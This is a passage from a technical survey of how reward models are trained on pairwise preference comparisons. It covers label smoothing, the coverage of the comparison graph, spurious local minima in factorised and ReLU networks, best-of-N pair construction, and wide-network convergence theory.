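For ρ = 0.1 this gives a gap of only about 0.05, and even for ρ = 1,000 the gap stops growing at 5.2.

For a pair with conflicting labels, however, the only resting point is a gap of 0 with labels of ½, so the algorithm erases what it has learned if training runs long enough. The guarantee of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao avoids this by requiring that β times the training time be much smaller than 1. Iterative Data Smoothing therefore still depends on stopping in time, but the window for stopping is much wider for frequently compared pairs.

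They first tested the method on the hard case from their theorem, extended to 10 and 20 responses, with 60 comparisons. The test loss of the ordinary fit fell at first and then rose, while that of Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling until it converged. This experiment used one random seed.

The second experiment trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A 6-billion-parameter reward model relabelled the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, so the true reward was known. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, whereas the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed reward models continued to gain it.

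These results are only loosely connected to the theory. The experiments set β to 0.7, so after two epochs a label keeps only 9 per cent of its original value, far outside the range the theorem covers. The implementation also returns to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which may explain part of the steady decline in the loss. In a text dataset almost every pair is unique, so "rarely compared" has to mean that few other comparisons involve similar responses, but the analysis with free scores does not define similarity in this sense.

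### Epochs and label smoothing in recent reward models

Later evidence does not support a strict limit of one epoch. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and found that more than one can help. Their benchmark mostly measures accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model scores the correct response highest of four. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but can greatly increase the loss. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a second epoch can improve the ordering of responses while making the probabilities worse.

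Ordinary label smoothing is a simpler alternative to Iterative Data Smoothing. It replaces the label 1 by 1 − ε for a small fixed ε, which changes the loss on a comparison to

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

The extra term increases the loss by a constant amount for each unit of gap. A pair with one label now has a finite best fit at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Every comparison also counts partly as a win for the loser, so the win graph is strongly connected whenever the comparisons link all the responses. However, smoothing biases the gaps of pairs with many labels towards zero. For a pair with a true preference of 75 per cent, ε = 0.1 lowers the fitted probability to 70 per cent.

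*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that smoothing clearly helped a model that scores music. The model was trained first on labels from another AI system and then on human labels. Without smoothing, the loss on real data rose substantially during the first stage, even though the loss on AI-labelled validation data stayed stable. Smoothing in that stage raised final accuracy from 75.2 to 77.8 per cent for musical quality and from 71.0 to 74.0 per cent for how well the music matched the request. The stopping point also mattered less with smoothing, because accuracy stayed within about one point of 75.3 per cent between 2,000 and 20,000 steps. The developers still stopped after 1.5 epochs.

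The gains are smaller in *GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model to express its preference as text. Ordinary smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4 to 69.1 per cent in one evaluation and from 82.1 to 82.5 per cent in another. A modified version reached 70.6 and 83.6 per cent.

Smoothing does not change the curvature of the loss at any given gap. The added term εΔ is linear in the gap, so the second derivative is still σ(1 − σ). With ε = 0.1 and free scores, the best fit to a single label has a gap small enough to keep the curvature ratio below 3. But gradient descent can still pass through larger gaps on the way there, where the curvature is as low as it would be without smoothing.

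## Which pairs are compared, and how coverage shapes the landscape

The curvature of the preference loss depends on which responses annotators compare, as well as on the size of the gaps between their scores. If annotators rarely compare two groups of responses with each other, the loss hardly changes when all scores in one group rise together. This thin coverage only flattens the loss if the reward is linear in its weights, but if the reward is factorised, it can also create spurious local minima, even when every label is correct.

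### The comparison graph and its Laplacian

Let m responses to one prompt have free scores, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of times that annotators compared responses i and j. These counts are the edge weights of the comparison graph. The graph's Laplacian L is the m × m matrix with each response's total number of comparisons on the diagonal and −nᵢⱼ elsewhere. For any vector v of changes to the scores,

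vᵀLv = Σ nᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The Hessian of the total preference loss has the same form, except that each nᵢⱼ is multiplied by σ(1 − σ) at the current gap. When all scores are equal, this factor is ¼ for every pair, so the Hessian is L/4.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is zero, and its eigenvector shifts all scores equally. The second-smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, gives the curvature in the flattest remaining direction. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and then the data do not determine the scores, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out.

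Suppose annotators compare every pair of four responses once. The Laplacian's second eigenvalue is then 4, from six pairs. If they instead compare the responses in a chain, A with B, B with C and C with D, the eigenvalue is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, from three pairs. Part of this difference comes from the amount of data, so *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) divides the Laplacian by the number of edges, which gives 0.67 for the full set of pairs and 0.20 for the chain. In the chain's flattest direction, the rewards of A and B rise while those of C and D fall, and only the comparison of B with C strongly constrains this change.

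The contrast grows with the number of responses. The table adds a star, in which annotators compare every response with the same one.

| Responses | Design | Pairs | Second eigenvalue | Per pair | Largest eigenvalue ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all against all | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | star | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 4 | chain | 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 5.8 |
| 100 | all against all | 4,950 | 100 | 0.020 | 1 |
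| 100 | star | 99 | 1 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 100 | chain | 99 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 | about 4,050 |

The value in the last column determines how fast gradient descent converges near equal scores. The largest curvature limits the step size, and the smallest determines how many steps of that size gradient descent needs along the flattest direction. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) proves a bound of this kind, in which the number of steps is at most proportional to the ratio of the largest number of comparisons for any one item to the algebraic connectivity.

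Slow training and scarce information are separate problems. With 100 responses, a star design, which compares one response with each of the others, needs about twice as many labels as an all-against-all design for the same precision in its flattest direction. Gradient descent also needs on the order of 100 times as many steps on the star design. A better optimiser can remove the need for the extra steps, but not for the extra labels.

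*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) compares gradient descent with Zermelo's iterative algorithm, which is specific to this model. Gradient descent was fairly competitive on random graphs with 1,000 items but much slower on three real datasets, including tennis results. It did worst on graphs with bottlenecks or very uneven numbers of comparisons per item.

### Coverage in feature space

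A reward model's shared weights link the comparison graphs of different prompts. For a linear reward ω·φ(x, y), the matrix Σ replaces the Laplacian L. Σ is the average of ddᵀ over all comparisons, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. The Hessian of the average loss at ω = 0 is Σ/4. If each response has its own indicator feature, Σ is L/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

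If annotators compare only responses written in the same language, their labels give no information about whether a French answer is better than an English one. Gradient descent then leaves the weight on language at its initial value, however long training lasts. If a few comparisons cross languages, the data determine the weight, but training moves it slowly and the estimate is noisy.

How much coverage a developer needs depends on how the reward will be used. Nika and colleagues measure coverage by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, so their bound on a policy's loss of reward worsens if any direction is poorly covered. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, need less. They first bound the error of the best fit ω̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

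‖ω̂ − ω\*‖\_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here ω\* are the weights of the generating reward, d is the number of features, B limits the length of the weight vector, λ is a small positive number, and γ is the smallest value of σ(1 − σ) over the permitted gaps. The subscript means errors count less in directions that few comparisons cover.

Their coverage condition is that

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) E[φ(x, π\*(x)) − v]‖

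is bounded, where π\*(x) is the best response to prompt x under r\*, the expectation is over prompts, and v is any fixed reference vector. So only one direction has to be well covered, the one from the reference to the average features of the best responses. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them carries no information about the first feature, but that feature does not affect the choice between them either. Setting v = (1, 0) removes it from the condition.

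Under this condition, the loss of reward shrinks like 1/√n for a pessimistic policy, which is chosen using lowered reward estimates for responses with poor coverage. Without pessimism, the loss may not shrink to zero. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average for every sample size above one.

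### Measuring coverage on real data

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the connectivity degree, a measure that also works for non-linear rewards. For two candidate rewards f and g, take the mean squared difference between their reward gaps on the training pairs and divide it by the same quantity on the test pairs. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio over all f and g. A small value means that two rewards can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test pairs. With free scores and test pairs drawn uniformly, the connectivity degree is proportional to the second eigenvalue of the Laplacian. For linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ\_Q^(−1/2) Σ\_P Σ\_Q^(−1/2), where P stands for the training pairs and Q for the test pairs.

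In one experiment, four linear heads were trained on a frozen Llama model, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The head trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2 per cent accuracy and the one trained on SHP reached 78.4. The heads trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, reached 74.0 and 74.8. Connectivity to the test pairs was highest for SHP (0.0015), followed by UltraFeedback (0.0009), HH-RLHF (0.0003) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.0001).

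The measure separates the two safety datasets from the others but does not rank the datasets by accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger reward gaps. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, so UltraFeedback's value of 0.0009 is surprisingly low. An eigenvalue this extreme may largely reflect sampling error in thousands of dimensions.

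Developers can also choose pairs to improve coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about the pair whose feature difference d has the largest dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d, which is the pair that past comparisons cover worst. On synthetic data with 16 responses, Pukdee and colleagues chose the distribution of rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy only when the true gaps were large. When the gaps were small, the labels were close to random and coverage was not the main limit on accuracy. The method also requires r\*, which developers don't know.

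### Extra correct data can create bad minima

*Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018) shows that factorised problems are more fragile than linear ones. It relaxes the uniform sampling that the matrix-completion theorems require. Each entry is first revealed with probability p, and an adversary who knows the whole matrix may then reveal more. This change seems harmless because all revealed entries are correct, so the learner only gains information.

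The convex method for matrix completion still works. It finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) that agrees with every observation. The true matrix also satisfies the extra constraints, so if it was the solution before, it remains the solution.

Gradient descent on the factors can fail. In the counterexample, the target is an n × n matrix of ones, and the model is wwᵀ. Split the rows and columns into two halves, and let entries whose row and column lie in the same half appear γ times as often as the rest. Now take the vector w with every coordinate equal to β in the first half and −β in the second, where

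γ = (1 + β²)/(1 − β²).

The gradient at w is proportional to γ(β² − 1) + (β² + 1), which is zero. Cheng and Ge prove that the Hessian is positive definite for β between 2^(−1/4) (about 0.84) and 0.9, or γ between about 5.8 and 9.5. The usual penalty on large rows has no effect because no coordinate dominates.

For example, suppose the learner sees 60 per cent of the entries within each half and 10 per cent of the others, so that γ = 6. At the bad minimum, the fitted entries are 0.71 within the halves and −0.71 between them. The mean squared error over the whole matrix is 1.51, whereas predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. If the learner discarded a random five sixths of the observations within the halves, sampling would be uniform, and in a large enough matrix the bad minimum would disappear.

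If all coordinates within each half are equal, this loss is a multiple of the two-variable example in the previous section, with 1 + a = γ. The bad minimum therefore exists for every γ above 3, a wider range than the proof covers. Entries within a half determine its coordinates only up to a common sign, and entries between the halves determine how the two signs are related. As in that example, correcting a wrong sign requires first raising the loss. In a convex loss, a weak link between groups would produce a nearly flat direction instead of this barrier.

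Uneven sampling can also make a spectral starting point bad. In a second example, the target has rank 2 and some entries appear only twice as often as others, yet one of the two leading singular vectors of the observed matrix is orthogonal to the true column space.

### Reweighting the observations

Cheng and Ge fix the problem by weighting the observed entries before training. They treat rows and columns as nodes of a graph and observed entries as edges. Under uniform sampling, the Laplacian of this graph is close, up to scale, to the Laplacian of the graph joining every row to every column. After the adversary adds entries, some weighting can still restore this closeness, because it is enough to give the original entries equal weight and the added ones zero.

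The algorithm does not require information about which entries the adversary added. It starts with all weights at zero and raises them over many rounds. In each round it approximately solves a convex problem that keeps the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the weighted Laplacian, measured relative to the target graph, close together. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of observed entries. A simpler correction based on the number of observations per row or column would fail because these numbers are all equal in the counterexample.

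For an n₁ × n₂ matrix with n₁ ≤ n₂, the guarantee requires

p ≥ Cμ⁶r⁶κ⁶ log(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁ε²),

with μ, r and κ as in the earlier theorems on matrix completion. With high probability, every local minimum of the reweighted loss then satisfies ‖UVᵀ − M\*‖² ≤ ε‖M\*‖². Recovery is only approximate, and Cheng and Ge leave exact recovery open. The requirement is also severe. Even with C = μ = κ = 1, a target of rank 10 and an error of ε = 0.01 would need a matrix with more than 10 billion rows before the bound on p fell below 1.

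### The same trap in comparisons

The counterexample also applies to a small factorised reward. Suppose two groups of users have one feature each, u₁ and u₂, and four items, A, B, C and D, also have one feature each. All users prefer A to B and C to D with a true reward gap of 1, so they choose the better item 73 per cent of the time. The first group compares A with B six times as often as C with D, and the second group does the reverse.

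Let d₁ be the difference between the features of A and B, and d₂ the difference between those of C and D. The four gaps are then u₁d₁, u₁d₂, u₂d₁ and u₂d₂. If these gaps could vary freely, the expected preference loss would be convex and the best fit would be correct. But as a function of the features, the loss has a spurious local minimum at u₁ = d₁ = 0.83 and u₂ = d₂ = −0.83. At this minimum, the model predicts that each group chooses the better item with probability 67 per cent in its frequent comparison and 33 per cent in its rare one. The model fits opposite tastes to the groups, although their true tastes are identical.

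This minimum exists whenever the ratio of frequencies exceeds about 3.1. Near the origin, the component in which the groups agree has a growth rate 1.4 times that of the component in which they disagree, so gradient descent usually reaches the correct solution from a very small random initialisation but can reach the wrong one from a larger initialisation.

This kind of imbalance can arise when annotators work mostly in one language or on one topic, or when developers merge a large safety dataset with a small general one and few comparisons link the two. The resemblance is only an analogy for a reward network that starts from pretrained weights, because neither Cheng and Ge's theorem nor the four-item example shows that such a network has these minima or that training would reach them.

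### Diversity among users

In a personalised reward, coverage also depends on whose preferences the data contain. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies rewards of the form λᵢ·φ(x, y), where a shared network φ computes features and the vector λᵢ holds user i's weights on them. If the features have an error g but the weights are correct, the mean squared error in the reward is E[gᵀGg], where G is the average of λᵢλᵢᵀ over users. If G has a zero eigenvalue, a feature error in the corresponding direction changes no current user's reward, so their comparisons cannot reveal it.

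Kang's diversity condition covers only errors that affect decisions. It considers alternative models whose user weights approach the true ones but whose top-ranked responses still lose users a fixed amount of reward. For all of these models, E[gᵀGg] must stay above some positive number. A full-rank G is sufficient. According to Kang's theorems, a greedy learner's total lost reward stays bounded if the condition holds. If it fails, every learner in a broad class loses reward at least proportional to log T over T rounds.

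However, the theorems' other assumptions already imply the condition. They require a compact set of models with continuous rewards, and under every model the best response must beat all others by a fixed margin. If the condition failed, compactness would give a sequence of alternatives whose rewards approach the true ones. Once an alternative's rewards differ from the true ones by less than half the margin, both rank the same response first and no reward is lost, a contradiction. The lower bound therefore never applies under these assumptions. Consistent with this, Kang's theorem for a fixed dataset does not assume diversity. Diversity may still affect how much data the learner needs, and it matters for a new user whose weights point in a direction that no earlier user's did.

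The simulations do not test what happens without diversity. In the main simulation, with 10 users, 10 features and 400,000 rounds, the cumulative loss of reward soon levelled off. In another, with fixed datasets from 10, 50 or 100 users, the loss fell roughly exponentially with sample size. The theory also assumes that the learner minimises the training loss exactly. That training loss is non-convex when both φ and the user weights are free, so the results do not show that gradient descent would succeed.

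### Best-of-N pairs

The way developers construct pairs can determine the learned reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions p⁺ and p⁻, the best-fitting reward is log(p⁺/p⁻), up to a constant for each prompt. If a developer takes chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model, the reward therefore measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, which need not match the response's quality.

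Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this result to a common procedure. A language model generates N responses, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either a random one of the others or the worst. The analysis is simplest if the rejected response is instead a fresh draw from the same model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than y under r\*, and F′ the same share for y′. When each individual response is rare, the learned gap between them is approximately

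(N − 1) log(F/F′).

The ranking agrees with r\*, but the size of the gap depends on N and on the model that generated the responses, not on how much better y is. The gap between a 90th-percentile response and the median one is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. In the two practical versions, the better response always wins, so no finite best fit exists unless the scores are bounded. As N grows, the best fit within a bounded convex class of rewards approaches the best fit for the corresponding version with independent draws.

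Pukdee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger N widens the gaps but lowers connectivity. Connectivity falls because the comparisons concentrate on the top responses and the graph approaches a star. When the rejected response is a fresh draw, the graph's structure alone accounts for little of the harm. With m equally likely responses and free scores, the second eigenvalue per comparison lies between 1/(m − 1) and 2/(m − 1) for every N, so raising N can at most halve it.

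The curvature of the logistic loss falls much further. With 16 equally likely responses, the chosen response (the best of N) is among the lowest four with probability (1/4)ᴺ, which is 1 in 16 for N = 2 and 1 in 65,536 for N = 8. In almost all other comparisons that include one of these four, it loses to a much better response, so the labels provide very little information about their order. If the rejected response is the worst of N, the comparison graph itself shrinks towards a single edge between the best and worst responses as N grows.

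On synthetic data, generating more responses per pair (a larger N) gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the judge, a larger N also helped when there were few pairs, but a smaller N never overtook it. In that setting, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Using N = 16 required a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses, so the better choice depends on the relative costs of labelling and generation.

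Developers can also change the distribution the N responses come from. The formula implies that the gap between two responses widens when more of the model's output falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by making responses in certain score ranges more or less common. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The researchers had predicted this for a task that separates harmful from acceptable answers.

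The result for school mathematics problems fits the theory less well. The theory favours plausible but incorrect solutions, yet accuracy rose when middle-scoring responses became rarer. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model's responses were already concentrated near the scores of correct solutions, so its middle-scoring responses scored higher than most of the incorrect answers in the test. To apply the principle, a developer therefore has to know where the responses that matter fall in the model's own distribution.

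## Network width and the convergence of gradient descent

Reward networks, unlike factorised rewards, contain non-linear units. Small networks with such units can have spurious local minima even with unlimited training data and exact scores instead of comparisons. Adding neurons removes many of these minima. Two theories show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum for infinitely wide networks, but comparison data do not always meet the theories' assumptions.

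### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its output is [z]₊ = max(z, 0). Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, fitted the network

[w₁·x]₊ + … + [wₙ·x]₊

to a target of the same form with k neurons. The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors, the target's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the loss is half the expected squared error. If n is at least k, the network can match the target exactly, so every local minimum with a positive loss is spurious.

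Safran and Shamir prove that spurious minima exist when n = k, for every size from 6 to 20. They had no formula for the critical points, so they used a computer-assisted proof. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, and a program with guaranteed precision then bounded three quantities at the final point: the length ε of the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, and the size B of the third derivatives nearby. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at distance t from this point is higher than at the point itself by at least

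t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If this number is positive for some small t, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. The result extends to inputs of any higher dimension and, in high dimensions, to nearly all randomly chosen targets.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each network size, up to 20 neurons, to see how often training reaches these minima. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a spurious minimum.

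| Neurons in the target | Same number in the network | One extra | Two or more extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

In the six-neuron minimum, five neurons each lie close to a different target neuron. The last neuron points away from the sixth target, and the other five partly make up for this by leaning slightly towards that target. Any small change raises the loss. The average loss at these minima is between 0.02 and 0.033, so the network still accounts for 97.5 to 99 per cent of the target's variance.

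Switching to comparisons changes this loss only slightly near the six-neuron minimum. As with the quadratic reward, training on exact reward gaps between independent Gaussian responses would remove the penalty on the squared mean of the score error. The mean error is (Σ‖wᵢ‖ − k)/√(2π), or about −0.009 at that minimum, and its square is only 0.2 per cent of the mean squared error. No theorem establishes whether the minimum remains after this change.

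### Why extra neurons help

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain the effect by splitting a neuron. Replacing one neuron w in a network at a spurious minimum with two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero.

Moving the two copies by small amounts u and −u, where u is perpendicular to w, doesn't change the output for most inputs, because both copies are active or both are inactive and the shifts cancel. Near the hyperplane w·x = 0, one copy can be active while the other is not, which raises the network's output slightly. If the network's scores are too low on average along this hyperplane, with each input weighted by (u·x)², the move lowers the loss, so the former minimum is now a saddle.

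Safran and colleagues prove that every non-global minimum with n ≤ k has at least one neuron that can be split to produce a saddle, provided that the neurons' lengths sum to at most k. In 500 runs for each size from 6 to 100, every minimum that gradient descent found met this condition, and splitting any of its neurons would have produced a saddle. The theorem covers only the minima that a larger network inherits from a smaller one, and does not rule out new ones.

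Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, use the symmetry of the target to prove that adding neurons can turn symmetric spurious minima into saddles, and that less symmetric minima require more added neurons.

Splitting a neuron can also lower the preference loss. For this loss, the relevant error is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that a response wins, averaged over its opponents. Splitting helps if the model underestimates how often responses near the neuron's hyperplane win. But the proof that such a neuron exists relies on formulas for squared error with Gaussian inputs, and nobody has extended it to comparisons.

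Extra neurons also make the landscape around the global minima less regular. If n = k, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. If n > k, the global minima form continuous families, and Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is not even locally convex around them. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails there. This condition requires that

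½‖∇F‖² ≥ λ(F − F\_min)

for some λ > 0, and it lets gradient descent converge at a steady rate without convexity. Nika and colleagues rely on it for linear rewards. A slightly larger network is therefore more likely to reach a global minimum, but this standard proof of fast convergence does not apply to it.

### Bad minima in wide networks

Widening a network does not remove every spurious minimum. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) cites a classical claim that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons has none. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a gap in the proof and a counterexample to the claim. For any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, some choice of target outputs creates a spurious minimum, however wide the network. Similar counterexamples exist for deep networks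 and a large class of smooth activation functions.

These constructions use target outputs chosen to create the minimum. Preference labels are binary and enter the loss through score differences, so the counterexamples do not show that a reward model has such minima on real comparisons.

In sigmoid networks, some bad local minima belong to connected sets of equal loss, from which a path leads to lower loss without the loss ever increasing. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) construct such minima in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*. They prove that every bad local minimum is of this kind if one layer is extremely wide and the layers after it become narrower. Plain gradient descent would still stop anywhere on such a set because the gradient is zero, though noise from random batches might move the weights along it.

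### The lazy regime applied to comparisons

If a network is wide enough, small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in its output. Each weight then stays so close to its initial value that the network behaves like its linear approximation

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the score at the initial weights θ₀. This is the lazy regime. The reward is linear in θ with fixed features g(x), so the preference loss is convex in θ.

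Let k(x, z) = g(x)·g(z) be the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on response z changes the score of response x. A comparison changes the weights along a difference of two gradients, g(x) − g(x′). The kernel between two pairs is the inner product of two such differences:

K = k(x, z) − k(x, z′) − k(x′, z) + k(x′, z′).

Suppose there are n comparisons, each with the chosen response first, and let pᵢ = 1 − σ(Δᵢ). With very small steps, the total loss L changes at the rate

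dL/dt = −pᵀKp ≤ −λ\_min(K)‖p‖²,

where K is now the n × n matrix of kernel values between the pairs. Every pᵢ is positive at a finite gap, so the loss keeps falling if λ\_min(K) > 0. Once the loss is small, pᵢ is close to the loss on pair i, and L falls at least as fast as about n/(λ\_min(K)t). Squared error would give exponential convergence under the same condition.

Whether λ\_min(K) is positive depends on the responses and the comparison graph. Let H be the kernel matrix over all distinct responses, with smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0. If no response appears in more than one pair, λ\_min(K) is at least 2λ₀. If annotators compare A with B, B with C and C with A, K has a zero eigenvalue at every width, because the three gaps must sum to zero. Training then converges within the space of possible gaps, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of K is at least λ₀ times that of the graph's Laplacian.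 Sparse comparisons can therefore slow a wide network, as they slow a model with a separate free score for each response.

Pairs of similar responses are also slow to learn. If k(x, x) = k(x′, x′) = 1 and k(x, x′) = 0.99, the pair's kernel value with itself is 0.02, compared with 2 for a pair of unrelated responses, so the similar pair's reward gap initially grows 100 times more slowly.

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the lazy regime to bound the error of a reward network trained on comparisons. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner chooses two options in each round and observes which is preferred. Verma and colleagues fit a ReLU network with the preference loss and a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. They assume that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, that inputs have length 1 and that the kernel matrix over the options from all rounds has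 a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0. The last assumption fails if the same option appears twice in that matrix.

With high probability, the error in the reward gap between any two options x and x′ is then at most νσ(x, x′) + 2ε′. Here σ(x, x′) is large if earlier comparisons cover the difference g(x) − g(x′) poorly, ν depends on the complexity of the problem, and ε′ is the error of the linear approximation.

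The required width is far beyond practice. For T rounds and L layers, one of the conditions on the width m is

m/(log m)³ ≥ C T¹⁴L¹⁸λ⁻⁸,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 comparisons, the factor T¹⁴ alone is 10⁴². The proof also assumes that the gradient of the training loss is exactly zero at the trained weights, without showing that gradient descent gets there. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the analysis to labels that arrive late and still assumes the lazy regime.

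Without a penalty, a network of fixed width may leave this regime. On separable comparisons the gaps grow without limit, so the weights must eventually move far enough for the linear approximation to fail. A network in this regime also doesn't learn new features. Safran and colleagues cite a proof that the neural tangent kernel cannot explain how a network learns even a single ReLU neuron, unless the width is exponential in the input dimension.

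### The mean-field limit applied to comparisons

The mean-field limit allows neurons to move far from their initial weights. The network's output is an average over its neurons, and as their number grows, a distribution μ over the neurons' weights describes the network:

r(x) = ∫ a[w·x]₊ dμ(a, w).

The reward gap between x and x′ is ∫ a([w·x]₊ − [w·x′]₊) dμ, which is linear in μ, so the preference loss is convex in μ. Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global minimum, because gradient descent only moves existing neurons and cannot create one at a distant point. Training could stop at a distribution where moving any neuron slightly would not lower the loss, even though adding a neuron elsewhere would.

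Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that this does not happen if the starting distribution covers every direction. Gradient descent with infinitely many neurons and very small steps then keeps some neurons near every direction. If a new neuron in some direction would lower the loss, the neurons already there grow until they do so, which contradicts the assumption that training has settled. Their theorem assumes that:

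- the loss is a smooth convex function of the network's outputs;
- multiplying a neuron's weights by c multiplies its contribution by a fixed power of c (a variant requires this only for the output weight);
- the starting distribution covers every direction;
- the neurons' contributions satisfy technical smoothness conditions, which need extra care for ReLUs because of their kink;
- the distribution of neurons converges as training continues.

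The preference loss satisfies the first assumption, and a difference between two outputs of the same neuron scales in the same way as a single output. The last assumption, that the distribution converges, fails if no finite best fit exists, because by the theorem its limit would be a global minimum. An infinitely wide network usually has no finite best fit to a dataset with one comparison per prompt.

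In 2020, Chizat and Bach studied the logistic loss on separable data. They again assumed that training converges, this time in direction, and proved that the limit has the largest margin among all infinitely wide networks with the same total weight. Lyu and Li's theorem for finite networks guarantees only the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

Weight decay restores a finite minimum. Take one pair of unit vectors x and x′ with x·x′ = ρ ≥ 0, and add the penalty (λ/2)∫(a² + ‖w‖²)dμ. The cheapest way to produce a gap Δ costs λΔ/c, with c = √(1 − ρ²), so the loss becomes

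−log σ(Δ) + (λ/c)Δ.

This is the loss under label smoothing with ε = λ/c. For λ = 0.05, the fitted gap is 2.94 if the responses are perpendicular but 0.60 if ρ = 0.99, so weight decay has a stronger effect on similar responses. The best fit is now finite, but the theorem still assumes that training converges, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor a finite width that is sufficient.

### Neural rewards learned from demonstrations

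The closest result to a global convergence theorem for a neural reward concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, use the reward network

r(x; θ) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ[θⱼ·x]₊.

The output weights bⱼ are random signs that stay fixed, so training changes only the first layer θ. The goal is to find the θ that makes the demonstrations most likely, assuming that the demonstrator follows the policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

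Computing this likelihood exactly would require the optimal policy for every candidate reward. Zhang and colleagues instead alternate single updates of the policy and the reward, with step sizes that let the policy adapt faster. They report that O(ε⁻⁸) steps are enough to reach an ε-approximate global optimum if the network is wide enough. In the theorem, ε bounds the average squared gradient. If the distance from the optimum is bounded, the theorem implies that on the order of ε⁻¹⁶ steps are enough to bring the error in the log-likelihood down to ε.

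A reward is globally optimal here if it maximises the likelihood of the given demonstrations. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the reward, and in the lazy regime the reward is almost linear in θ. The objective is therefore concave up to an error of order 1/√m, and a point with zero gradient is close to a global maximum. Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method may not recover the reward that generated the demonstrations, let alone the intended one.

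The theorem makes three assumptions besides a very wide network. The distribution of visited states must converge to a stationary distribution at a geometric rate under every policy. The update for action values must be a contraction, so that it has a unique fixed point. The inputs must not concentrate near any hyperplane through the origin, so that few neurons switch on or off when the weights change slightly.

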